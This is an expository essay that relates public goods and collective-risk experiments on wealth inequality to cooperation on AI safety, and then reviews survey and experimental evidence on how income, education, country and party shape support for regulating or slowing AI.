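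Hariskos and colleagues studied how people choose between the first two rules. Groups of four competed in a ten-minute word-encryption task, and the two best performers started with more money. Under weak inequality the rich had 25 units and the poor 15, and under strong inequality they had 30 and 10. Two players contributed first, and the other two saw those contributions before choosing their own. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every member of the group, including the contributor, so players were tempted to free-ride.

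Hariskos and colleagues found that people with nothing at stake mostly favoured having everyone contribute equal proportions of their endowments. The players leaned towards the rule that saved them money, which was equal amounts for the rich and equal proportions for the poor. Total contributions were lower under strong inequality. Of the earlier experiments that Hariskos and colleagues list, several found that unequal endowments reduced contributions, two found an increase, and two found no effect.

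In *Cooperation and coordination in heterogeneous populations* (Wang, Couto and colleagues, 2023), 558 people played in pairs for 20 rounds. Both players earned a reward in any round in which their joint contributions reached a threshold. About 90% of pairs with equal money succeeded, even when one player's contributions counted for two or three times as much as the other's. Pairs succeeded less often when one player had two or three times as much money. Most of these failures happened because the richer player, or both players, gave less than half of their money. The poorer player alone was responsible for only a small minority of failures. Yet when the researchers asked afterwards what would have been fair, the most common answer was that both players should give the same proportion of their money.

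This is also one of the few experiments that allowed for Olson's large member. When one player's contributions counted for more, that player gained enough from the reward to pay for it alone. Few pairs took advantage of this, and on average both players gave about the same. The common version of the public goods game rules out Olson's case. As Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues (2025) explain in *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games*, modellers normally assume that no player's own return covers the cost of a contribution, because otherwise there would be no dilemma to study. So the many experiments that use this version don't show whether a member with a very large stake would act alone.

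### When inequality raises the total

The strongest evidence that inequality can help comes from Hauser and colleagues (*Nature*, 2019), who found that groups gained most when the members whose contributions did the most good also had the most money. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) tests whether this result holds for different kinds of public good. It is the most thorough experiment on the question so far, with 16 versions of the game and more than 1,600 participants.

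In ten of the versions, two students played together for at least 20 rounds. Each round the pair received 48 coins, split either 24 and 24 or 36 and 12. They decided separately how many coins to contribute, and the experimenters multiplied each contribution by the player's productivity. Some pairs were equal in both money and productivity, some differed only in money, and some only in productivity. The more productive player had more money in "aligned" pairs and less in "misaligned" pairs.

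Half of these ten versions had linear returns. The players split the multiplied contributions equally, so every coin added the same amount to the total. The other half had a threshold. Both players received 20 coins if the multiplied contributions reached half of the maximum possible, and nothing extra otherwise.

#### Linear returns

Aligned inequality can help when returns are linear. Suppose, for example, that one player's coins are multiplied by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3, and that both players contribute everything.

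| Who has the coins | Total after multiplication | Each player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Both have 24 | 76.8 | 38.4 |
| More productive player has 36, the other 12 | 84.0 | 42.0 |
| Less productive player has 36, the other 12 | 69.6 | 34.8 |

Giving more money to the more productive player raises the total because more coins go through the higher multiplier. Both players also gain from full cooperation, with the rich player going from 36 coins to 42 and the poor player from 12 to 42. In the misaligned pair, where the less productive player is richer, full cooperation would leave the rich player with 34.8 coins after starting with 36, however willing the other player is to cooperate.

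The students behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. They contributed about 70% of their coins in equal pairs, in pairs that differed only in productivity, and in aligned pairs, but only about 55% in misaligned pairs. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds in aligned pairs, 26.1% in pairs that differed only in money, and 18.3% in misaligned pairs. Aligned pairs made the largest total gain. Inequality raised the total only when the more productive player had more money. Otherwise, unequal money lowered contributions.

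Wang and colleagues attribute the cooperation to reciprocity. When one player gave more in one round, the other tended to give more in the next, so players could reward generosity and punish stinginess. Giving everything was also an obvious goal for both players because it left them with the same number of coins.

#### A threshold

When the pair had to reach a contribution threshold, every version with unequal money did worse, whether or not it was aligned. For example, two equally productive players with 36 and 12 coins need to contribute 24 coins between them, and each receives 20 if they do.

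| Rule | Rich pays | Poor pays | Rich ends with | Poor ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 0 | 0 | 36 | 12 |
| Same amount | 12 | 12 | 44 | 20 |
| Same proportion | 18 | 6 | 38 | 26 |
| Same final sum | 24 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

If both players pay the same amount, each gains 8 coins. If they pay the same proportion of their coins, the rich player gains only 2 and the poor player gains 14. A rule that left both with the same final sum would make the rich player worse off than if nobody paid. Rich and poor players therefore both want the group to succeed, but they prefer different rules. If they each started with 24 coins, all the rules would require the same payments and they would not disagree.

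Many unequal pairs contributed too little in the early rounds, and others contributed more than necessary. Reciprocity couldn't correct these mistakes, because when one player gives more towards a fixed target, the other can safely give less. Wang and colleagues found that one player's contribution had a weak or negative relationship with the other's previous contribution.

Aligned pairs were a partial exception. As in Olson's argument, the rich and productive player paid for the whole threshold alone in a substantial proportion of these pairs, but aligned pairs still reached the threshold less often than equal pairs did.

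Wang and colleagues also built a model in which players dislike unequal sacrifices. A player's satisfaction is

u = π − β·|c₁ − c₂| / max(e₁, e₂) − γ·|c₁/e₁ − c₂/e₂|,

where π is the player's payoff, c₁ and c₂ are the two contributions, and e₁ and e₂ are the players' endowments. The number β measures how much players dislike paying different amounts, and γ measures how much they dislike paying different proportions. With linear returns, the model fitted the results best when players cared only about proportions (β = 0). With a threshold, it fitted well only if they cared about both. Two ideas of fairness that conflict when players are unequal therefore seem to matter more when a group has a fixed target to reach.

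The remaining six versions had four players, with two of each type. Aligned inequality again gave the largest gain with linear returns, and unequal groups again did worse with a threshold. In the threshold game, unequal pairs had improved with practice, but groups of four had low success rates throughout.

### Which kind of public good is AI safety?

Some contributions to AI safety have roughly linear returns. An extra test may find one more fault, and a published method for detecting deception in a model helps everyone who uses it, even if other companies contribute nothing. The richest companies have the most computing power, the most specialists and the most capable models to study, so they are probably the most productive contributors. Concentrated wealth could therefore be an advantage for this kind of work, if those companies are willing to contribute.

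Limits on how fast companies develop AI are closer to a threshold, because an agreement among most of the leading companies may achieve little if one equally capable company stays outside it. The members also have to agree on how much each gives up, and they start from very different positions. An equal limit on computing power would restrict a large company heavily and a small one not at all, whereas an equal percentage cut would keep the leader ahead. The experiments suggest that inequality does the most harm when members have to divide the burden, since they may all want an agreement and still fail to reach one.

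Nobody knows where the threshold for AI lies, if there is one, and in the collective-risk game this kind of uncertainty takes away the selfish reason to complete the target. Suppose the players know only that the target lies between €80 and €160, with every amount equally likely, and that each of them has paid €20 and has €20 left. One more euro lowers the chance of missing the target by one in 80, which is worth 22.5 cents to each player and €1.35 to the whole group. A player who keeps the euro has a 55% chance of still having it at the end, so keeping it is worth 55 cents. Paying the euro therefore helps the group but leaves the person who pays worse off, as with the embankment.

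Wang and colleagues left uncertainty about the threshold out of their experiment. A danger with an unknown threshold may combine the disadvantages of linear and threshold games, because players are tempted to free-ride and also disagree about fair shares. It might instead make reciprocity useful again, since every contribution would do some good. These experiments don't settle which effect is stronger. Limits on frontier AI probably resemble the threshold games more than the linear ones, but that judgement is based only on a rough resemblance.

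### Protecting oneself or one's own group

In these games, nobody can escape the shared danger alone. Outside the laboratory, rich people can often buy private protection, and that can break up a group that would otherwise cooperate. Suppose the fair rule for the six players in Barcelona is that each pays half of what they have, but any player can instead buy a shelter for €18 that lowers their own chance of loss from 90% to 20%. The player with €60 would keep €30 by paying a fair share, but could expect to keep €33.60 by buying the shelter, even if the group failed. The player with €50 could expect €25.60 instead of €25. Everyone else would do better by paying their fair share.

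If the two richest players buy shelters and stop contributing, the other four have €130 between them and must contribute €120 to succeed. That would leave them with €10 in total, while contributing nothing would leave them with €13 on average, so they have no reason to continue. The rich end up slightly better off than under cooperation, but the other four can expect to keep only a fifth of the €65 they would have kept between them.

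No experiment described here offers players exactly this choice, but two come close. Vicens and colleagues describe an earlier climate game by Burton-Chellew and colleagues in which players differed in both wealth and risk. Cooperation fell when the rich faced less risk than the poor, though some rich players were reluctant to contribute even when their risk was higher.

In *Inequality, role reversal and cooperation in multiple group membership settings* (2021), Lange, Schmitz and Schwirplies divided 456 students at the University of Hamburg into groups of six, each made up of two teams of three. Players could keep their points or give them to their own team, to the other team, or to all six players. A point given to one's own team was worth 0.5 to each of its three members, 1.5 in total. A point given to everyone was worth 0.35 to each of the six players, 2.1 in total. In some groups every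 player had 30 points, and in others each member of one team had 40 and each member of the other had 20.

In the first part of the experiment, players in equal groups gave 29.5% of their points to the fund for everyone and 15.1% to their own team. Poor players in unequal groups kept about as much for themselves, but gave less to everyone (25.5%) and more to their own team (20.4%). Rich players kept 66% for themselves and gave less to both funds, with 20.6% going to everyone and 12.2% to their own team. On average, players in unequal groups earned a little less than those in equal groups.

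The poor turned towards their own side, while the rich mainly kept their money. Some of these differences could be due to chance. In what players gave to everyone, the rich differed only weakly significantly from those in equal groups and from the poor.

Lange and colleagues also made some rich players spend five rounds as poor ones before giving them their money back. Afterwards, their giving to the common fund fell by about six percentage points less than that of players who had always been rich. This result was also only weakly significant, and governments can't easily make rich people live as poor people.

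People are probably less tempted to rely on private protection against the gravest AI risks than against climate change. If people lost control of AI systems that could kill everyone, money would not obviously save anyone. But wealth protects people from lesser harms, such as lost wages or fraud, so a rich person who thinks mainly of those harms has less reason to pay for common safety. Countries may also see less reason to cooperate if they believe their own AI systems will defend them, even if that belief is wrong.

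### Real communities and countries

Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly agrees with the results of the threshold games. In *Participation in Heterogeneous Communities* (2000), Alberto Alesina and Eliana La Ferrara combined survey answers about group membership with data on American localities, and found that people in more unequal places were less likely to belong to groups. Hariskos and colleagues read this as evidence that income inequality reduces the public goods that local communities provide for themselves.

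Farmers who share irrigation canals face a similar problem to the households by the river. In a 2000 study of 48 irrigation communities in South India, Pranab Bardhan found that canals tended to be in worse condition where land was more unequally divided. On average, the drawbacks of inequality outweighed any benefit from having a large landowner who, as Olson's argument suggests, might need enough water to maintain the canals alone.

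Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer (1997) compared surveys from 29 market economies and found that people in countries with higher and more equal incomes were more likely to say that most others can be trusted. Trust matters in the collective-risk game because a player should contribute only if the others are likely to contribute too.

All three findings are correlations. Unequal places also differ from equal ones in their history, ethnic composition and quality of government, and any of these could affect both inequality and cooperation. Cooperation may also reduce inequality, since well-maintained canals may help the smallest farms prosper, and people who trust one another may vote for more redistribution. Hariskos and colleagues make the same point about inequality research in general, which relies heavily on comparing countries and states at one point in time. They ran an experiment so that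 they could assign inequality at random.

These communities also differ from the groups that would have to limit AI. Villagers can see who has cleared the canal, and they deal with one another for decades. They also provide many public goods through voluntary effort, whereas a state can raise taxes. Hariskos and colleagues cite a theory by Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard in which greater inequality leads to more public spending, because a middle-income voter gains more from taxing the rich when average income is further above their own. Inequality may therefore weaken voluntary cooperation but increase support for compulsory measures.

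### How far the games apply to states and companies

The laboratory experiments show cause and effect clearly, but in situations that differ greatly from the ones that matter. Players in Barcelona earned an average of about €18, and students in Hamburg earned less than €13 for an hour. Nobody was risking their life, livelihood or country. Tavoni and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to climate policy, where the threshold is uncertain and losses will differ between countries.

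People who negotiate for a country or a company also answer to others. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, studied this with a collective-risk game in which groups chose representatives to play for them and could vote them out between games. As the title indicates, players elected representatives who extorted cooperation from the other side. An elected leader may therefore bargain harder than the average voter would, and a group that reaches its target in this way may divide the contributions very unevenly.

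In most of the games, players also learned after every round exactly what each of the others had paid. That information makes pledges credible and lets players respond to one another. A company's restraint is much harder to observe, since outsiders may not know how fast it is training its next model or how much it spends on safety. Pledges about AI may therefore work less well than pledges did in Magdeburg unless somebody can check them.

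The experiments are more useful for showing how cooperation fails than for predicting how often it will fail. Rich and poor players preferred different rules in several studies, across different countries and amounts of money, so there is reason to expect the same dispute between large and small AI companies or between rich and poor states. The success rates are a much weaker guide, because in two versions of the same game, two in ten groups succeeded in one city and every group succeeded in another.

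The largest difference between these games and AI risk is that no player earns money by actively increasing the danger, whereas some AI companies may. In the collective-risk game, a player who pays nothing keeps some money but makes disaster more likely only by failing to help prevent it. The rich players in these experiments had more to lose than the poor and no reason to want the group to fail.

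## Who wants AI restrained, by income, education and occupation

In the games, both rich and poor players wanted to avoid the loss. With AI, people on good incomes may also expect to profit from the technology. Surveys only partly support the simple prediction that the poor therefore want AI restrained and the rich don't. Poorer Americans expect less benefit from AI than richer ones do, but in a study of seven countries, people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to say that AI needs regulation. These findings seem to contradict each other largely because the survey questions were different.

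### Support for regulation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, which the polling company Dynata ran online in December 2025. In one question, respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28, and national averages ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

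Lundgren and Tallberg then estimated how each characteristic relates to the answer when the others stay the same, including country, age, knowledge of AI and whether people see AI as a risk. Compared with people with low incomes, people with high incomes scored 0.62 points higher on support for regulation, and people with middle incomes scored 0.39 points higher. University graduates scored 0.66 points above people with no more than lower secondary schooling. People who saw AI as a risk to society scored 0.63 points above those who saw it as an opportunity, about the same as the gap between high and low incomes.

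Occupation made no significant difference. Managers and professionals gave almost exactly the same answers as manual workers once income and education were taken into account. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that concern about losing jobs to AI is widely shared across occupations. But the question doesn't mention jobs, so it may not capture that concern.

The income and education gaps should be read with some caution. Lundgren and Tallberg did not specify this analysis before collecting the data, and they call it exploratory. People with little schooling made up only 3% of the British sample and 5% of the Indian one, so a few respondents count for as many as 17 people each. "Low income" also covers 54% of the British sample but 11% of the Chinese one. About 39% of respondents failed a test of whether they were reading the questions. Careless answers tend to pull a group's average towards the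 middle of the scale, so if people with less education answered more carelessly, the survey would understate their support for regulation.

### Which rules people prefer

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment to find out what people want from AI regulation, asking them to choose between proposals whose features varied at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation, had either governments or technology firms write the rules, and made those rules either national or international.

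Because the proposals' features were assigned at random, those aimed at safety and those aimed at innovation were alike on average in everything else, so any difference in how often people chose them must come from the aim. People chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. These figures include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. They imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time when the aims differed. People's preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, at 2.9 points each.

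The table gives the same gaps by country, in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks a gap that chance could explain.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
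| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Differences between countries are larger than most differences between classes. German and British respondents strongly preferred safety to innovation, while Chinese and Indian respondents had little preference between the two. Lundgren and Tallberg think people in China and India may care more about growth because both countries have large AI industries and are at earlier stages of economic development.

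People in China preferred national rules on AI to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. These two countries lead in AI, and any worldwide limit on frontier AI would need both, but their negotiators would have less public encouragement than those elsewhere. This doesn't mean the public opposes international rules. When people across the seven countries rated each proposal separately, even the less popular ones scored above the middle of the scale on average.

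The experiment also gives some support to the argument that people accept more risk when they expect to gain. In all three areas, people who expected AI to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly than people who expected to benefit. This doesn't prove the argument, since a general dislike of AI could lead people both to expect bad effects and to prefer safety.

#### Elites and everyone else

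Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people they counted as elite, who had high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger. The groups did not differ significantly on international rules.

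The people most likely to say that AI requires regulation may want different things from regulation. Someone can favour it because they think that clear rules help companies sell their products, or that governments should have the last word, without wanting AI to develop more slowly.

Differences between countries may explain part of the gap between elites and other people. High-income people made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only about 13% of the samples in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The elite group therefore probably contained a disproportionate number of Indians and Chinese. Respondents in those two countries had the weakest preference for safety, and Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government. Lundgren and Tallberg do not describe adjusting the elite comparison for this, so their figures may overstate how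 much elites and other people disagree within a country.

### Slowing or banning advanced AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults, conducted between May and July 2023, to build two scores for support for restraining AI, each running from 1 to 7. The score for slowing AI combined support for public campaigns and for government regulation that would slow its development, and averaged 4.79. The score for bans combined support for banning AI smarter than humans and for global bans on data centres large enough to train such systems and on developing sentient AI, and averaged 4.71.

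Education had no effect on support for slowing AI or for bans. Income had no effect on support for slowing AI, but people with higher incomes were slightly more supportive of bans. An increase of one standard deviation in income raised the score for bans by about a tenth of a point. That effect was on the edge of statistical significance after Bullock and colleagues controlled for how dangerous people thought AI was and how much they trusted governments, AI companies and the technology.

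Perceived danger mattered far more. A one-standard-deviation increase in it was associated with about three-quarters of a point more support for slowing AI and almost one point more support for bans. Gender, age, race, politics, income, education and exposure to AI together explained only 6–8% of the differences in people's support. Adding trust and perceived danger raised that share to 46%.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that people with high incomes may worry more about a powerful technology's effects on society, but they did not test this. The survey is also more than three years old, and the politics of AI may have changed since. In 2023 conservatives were somewhat more likely than liberals to support bans, but by 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast.

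### What American polls of 2026 show about class

The clearest class divide is in what people expect for themselves. In June 2026, Ipsos polled 1,533 Americans aged 18 to 75 who were working or looking for work. The poll was commissioned by Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as a liberal group. Groundwork takes sides on the issue, and its spokesman Alex Jacquez called the results "yet another class divide" and spoke favourably of a public stake in AI companies.

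Among workers with a college degree, 46% expected AI to improve their job by helping with some tasks, compared with 19% of those with a high school education, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026). Higher earners were also more likely to expect an improvement, including four in ten of those earning $100,000 or more. Semafor reported 19% for workers earning less than $50,000, the same figure Groundwork gives for those with a high school education, so the exact size of the income gap is uncertain. One in ten workers earning less than $50,000 thought AI would replace their job, twice the share among high earners.

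But workers broadly agreed about the economy as a whole. Asked to choose between two statements in Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), 67% said that AI would make the experience of work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, and 30% said that it would improve it by freeing up time. The answers were consistent across income and education, according to Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026). Half of all workers thought the benefits would go only or mostly to business owners and executives, and 6% thought they would go only or mostly to workers.

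High earners are therefore more optimistic about their own jobs, but not about other people's. Pew Research Center (2025) found the same distinction earlier in an October 2024 survey of 5,273 workers, in which lower- and middle-income workers were more likely than high earners to expect AI to reduce their own job opportunities.

Quinnipiac University, which has no campaign on AI, interviewed 1,397 American adults by telephone in March 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the answers by household income:

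| | Under $50,000 | $50,000–100,000 | $100,000–200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 29% | 35% | 36% | 52% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 79% | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| Very concerned about AI | 40% | 39% | 39% | 31% |
| Can hardly ever trust AI's information | 36% | 22% | 23% | 17% |

Excitement and trust rose with income, but concern hardly changed until household income passed $200,000, and three-quarters of people above that level were still concerned. Results for this top group are the most affected by chance because it contains relatively few people. College graduates were more excited than people without a degree (43% versus 31%) and more concerned (86% versus 77%). White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (71% and 73%).

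Knowledge of AI may explain why graduates are both more concerned and more excited about it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Hartley and colleagues also found that workers who used AI more thought they were more likely to lose their job to it. People with higher incomes use AI more and feel better informed about it, so they have more chances to enjoy its benefits and to notice its dangers.

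#### Polls of working-class people alone

Some of the most widely quoted figures come from polls that included no richer group for comparison. Working Families Power, an organising and advocacy group that works with the Working Families Party, commissioned one such poll, of 2,511 working-class registered voters. The poll defined class unusually carefully, by family income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether a person could live on savings or other support after losing a job. According to The New Republic, 73% were concerned that AI would cause job losses in the United States, and 62% worried that it could affect their own job, their household income or the jobs of people close to them. At least 80% wanted government support for retraining.

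These figures show that working-class voters are worried, but not that they are more worried than other people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% of all adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities. Some of the wording in Working Families Power's poll also invited agreement. For example, 73% agreed that AI should "work for working people, not just make billionaires richer", which few people of any class would reject.

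Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) covers a similar poll of workers who earn less than $50,000, conducted by HarrisX for Merit America, a non-profit that offers job training. Of those polled, 48% saw potential in AI, while 52% were fearful or unsure of what it might do to their jobs. Merit America has an interest in showing that workers need new skills, and its poll also included no better-paid workers for comparison.

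Working Families Power also found that 60% wanted a pause in building data centres while their effects are studied. The main worries were local. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% of adults opposed a data centre in their own community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. People who object to higher bills might not support limits on AI in distant data centres that don't affect those bills.

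#### The pace of AI, and party

Large majorities of Americans say AI is moving too fast. In May 2026, 71% said so in a YouGov poll for the Economist (YouGov, 2026). In October, 64% said so in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% too slow. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

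These reports break the answers down by party and age, not by income or education. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In a YouGov poll from around the start of June, 66% of Republicans had said so, but the two polls used different questions, so the drop may not reflect a real change in opinion.

Party affiliation complicates any comparison by class. A June Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults found that 53% worried about AI putting someone in their household out of work, a concern Konduparty (2026) describes as broadly shared across education levels. It was more common among Democrats (61%) than Republicans (47%). According to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026), Democrats now attract more graduates, while Republicans have gained working-class voters. A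 graduate's concern about AI may therefore reflect their politics rather than their job or income.

### Comparing answers to the same question

The findings conflict much less when sorted by what people were asked. Class differences are sharpest on whether people expect AI to help their own jobs, which isn't one of the four outcomes (worry, support for some regulation, support for slowing or banning advanced AI, and action).

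| What people were asked about | Source | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to their own job | Groundwork Collaborative | High earners expect more | Graduates expect more |
| Worry about AI | Quinnipiac University | Little difference below $200,000, slightly less above | Graduates somewhat more worried |
| Some regulation | Lundgren and Tallberg | High earners more supportive | Graduates more supportive |
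| Slowing AI | Bullock and colleagues | No difference | No difference |
| Banning advanced AI | Bullock and colleagues | High earners very slightly more supportive | No difference |
| Action | None of these surveys | | |

The only clear sign that richer and better-educated people want more done about AI comes from the broadest question, whether it requires regulation. Across the seven countries, support for regulation was only weakly correlated with seeing AI as a risk (0.11). It was more closely linked to a willingness to work with other countries on global problems (0.23). In the American survey, by contrast, perceived danger had correlations of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans. The surveys covered different places and years, and combining seven countries could hide stronger relationships within individual countries, but the gap is large enough to suggest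 that the questions measure different attitudes.

Agreeing that AI requires regulation may partly reflect confidence in governments and rules in general. Richer and better-educated people may also be readier to express an opinion on a technical subject. In the Quinnipiac poll, 24% of people with household incomes below $50,000 said they knew hardly anything about AI, compared with 8% of those above $200,000. People who know little about a technology may choose "neither agree nor disagree" even if they don't want companies left alone. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates adjust for knowledge of AI, but only as measured by three quiz questions, such as naming an AI company.

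Worry about AI is common in every class, so the prediction that the poor would be much more anxious than the rich mostly fails. The American evidence from 2023 shows almost no class divide on slowing or banning AI, and the elite comparison suggests that the most privileged people may be less committed to safety. These findings give little support to the idea that a large poor majority is demanding restraint against the wishes of a rich minority. The public as a whole seems to lean towards caution. The people with the most to gain from AI, such as founders and large shareholders, are too few to show up in these surveys.

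### Causes, strength of feeling and cost

These surveys can't show why opinions differ. People with high incomes also tend to have more education, use AI more at work, and know more about it, and any of these could shape their views. Even the conjoint experiment shows only that the features of a proposal affect people's choices, because researchers can't assign income at random. Comparing people of different classes doesn't show how a poor person's opinion would change if AI made them richer, or a programmer's if it took their job. To learn that, researchers have to vary what people are told about jobs and profits.

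The surveys also don't measure strength of feeling well. In the Associated Press poll, large majorities of nearly equal size called keeping AI under human control and protecting workers very important, and most people said the same about growing the economy and limiting environmental harm. Respondents did not have to choose among these goals, so they could call all of them important. Politics depends on salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others, and a person who is "somewhat concerned" about AI may still vote on the cost of housing. Agreement in a poll doesn't show that any votes would change, although Ravi Mangla of Working Families Power described AI as a "political layup" for candidates.

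Finally, Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals set safety against innovation but left out the effects of less innovation, such as lower wages, higher prices or delayed medical treatments. Actual limits on AI would have such effects, which could change the class pattern in either direction. Higher prices would hurt poorer households most, while delays to better AI tools would at first hurt high earners more, since they use AI most and are most likely to expect it to improve their jobs.

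## Experiments that change who gains and who loses

In several survey experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups different accounts of who will gain and who will lose from AI, or let some groups try the technology, and then compare the groups' answers to the same policy questions. Most of the questions are about rules for AI at work, taxes and social spending, so the answers relate only indirectly to catastrophic risk.

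Political economists have mostly expected people who learn that a technology can do their work to become more afraid of losing their jobs, and therefore to want insurance from the state. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, call this the risk-insurance framework. The insurance may be compensation, such as unemployment benefit, or help in finding other work, such as retraining, which researchers call activating policy. Haslberger and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that, in most studies that measured people's exposure to automation, those at greater risk were more supportive of compensation or redistribution. Experiments that changed what people knew about the risk gave the framework much less support.

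### Lost jobs, new jobs and profits

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports the survey that deals most directly with how gains are shared. It covered 24,493 people in 11 countries, made up of the United States, South Korea, the United Kingdom and eight other European countries, including Italy and Norway. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, with support ranging from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

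The survey also measured how strictly people wanted to regulate AI in the workplace under different assumptions about jobs and profits. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI destroyed jobs without raising firms' profits, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

Surprisingly, respondents wanted stricter rules when replacing workers with AI brought a firm no extra profit than when it did. Suppose a firm has 100 workers on €40,000 a year and replaces 20 of them with AI. If the AI costs as much as the wages it saves, the 20 workers lose €800,000 a year between them and the firm earns nothing extra. If the AI costs half as much, the workers lose the same amount and the firm's owners gain €400,000. The gap between owners and workers is wider in the second case, so people who mainly resented unequal gains would want stricter rules there.

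There are several possible reasons. Respondents may see job cuts that earn nothing as pointless, but take a profit as a sign that the technology has made something better or cheaper. They may also think a profitable firm is less likely to cut its other 80 jobs. And a government can tax profits to help those who lose. A 25% tax on the €400,000 would raise €100,000 a year, or €5,000 for each worker who lost a job, whereas the first firm would have no extra profit to tax.

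These reasons have different consequences for AI policy. If people accept profits because a government can share them out, they should accept them less when they doubt that it will. If they think productive change is worth some disruption, concentrated profits alone may not turn them against AI.

The employer's profit is also only part of the gain. When AI costs the first firm as much as it saves in wages, the €800,000 goes to the company that sells the AI, which spends some of it on chips and electricity. Respondents who think only of the firm and its workers will overlook this income, even though it is how the companies that build frontier AI make money. People might react differently if they knew that the money saved on wages had gone to a few technology companies.

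The effect of new jobs is easier to explain, since they give workers a share of the gains. The result agrees with the earlier calculation, in which people who share in the gains accept more danger, but the danger here was unemployment rather than death.

Left-leaning respondents wanted stricter rules than right-leaning ones, but the assumptions about jobs changed views across the political spectrum, and affected radical-right voters as much as anyone else. Sacchi and Buzzelli see this as an opportunity for progressive parties to campaign for regulation that protects workers, though the survey measured what people wanted from regulation, not how they would vote.

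The fieldwork took place in 2024 and 2025, before the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026. Sacchi and Buzzelli therefore treat the results as a baseline. Public opinion has also grown more pessimistic since the fieldwork in at least one of the 11 countries, the United States. According to Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose by seven percentage points in two years, to around seven in ten.

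### Optimistic and pessimistic accounts of AI

Politicians seldom discuss a single firm and instead tell voters broader stories about whether a technology will make the country richer or put people out of work. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested three such stories on 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024.

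Each participant read one of three short statements by a fictional politician, or no statement. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain, made both sets of predictions, and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Participants could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about what they had read.

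Among people who read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, compared with that group.

| | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Would sign a petition about AI | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

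The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention from about 64% to about 71%. It also had a large effect on the reasons people gave, which suggests they took in the message about jobs. The results were similar in the three countries, despite their different welfare systems and levels of robot use.

The statements combined a prediction with a promise, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants may have wanted intervention because the politician predicted job losses or because the promise to protect workers made intervention seem normal. "Intervention" is also ambiguous. Subsidies for AI companies are a form of intervention, and the optimistic and balanced statements raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.3 and 3.6 points, respectively.

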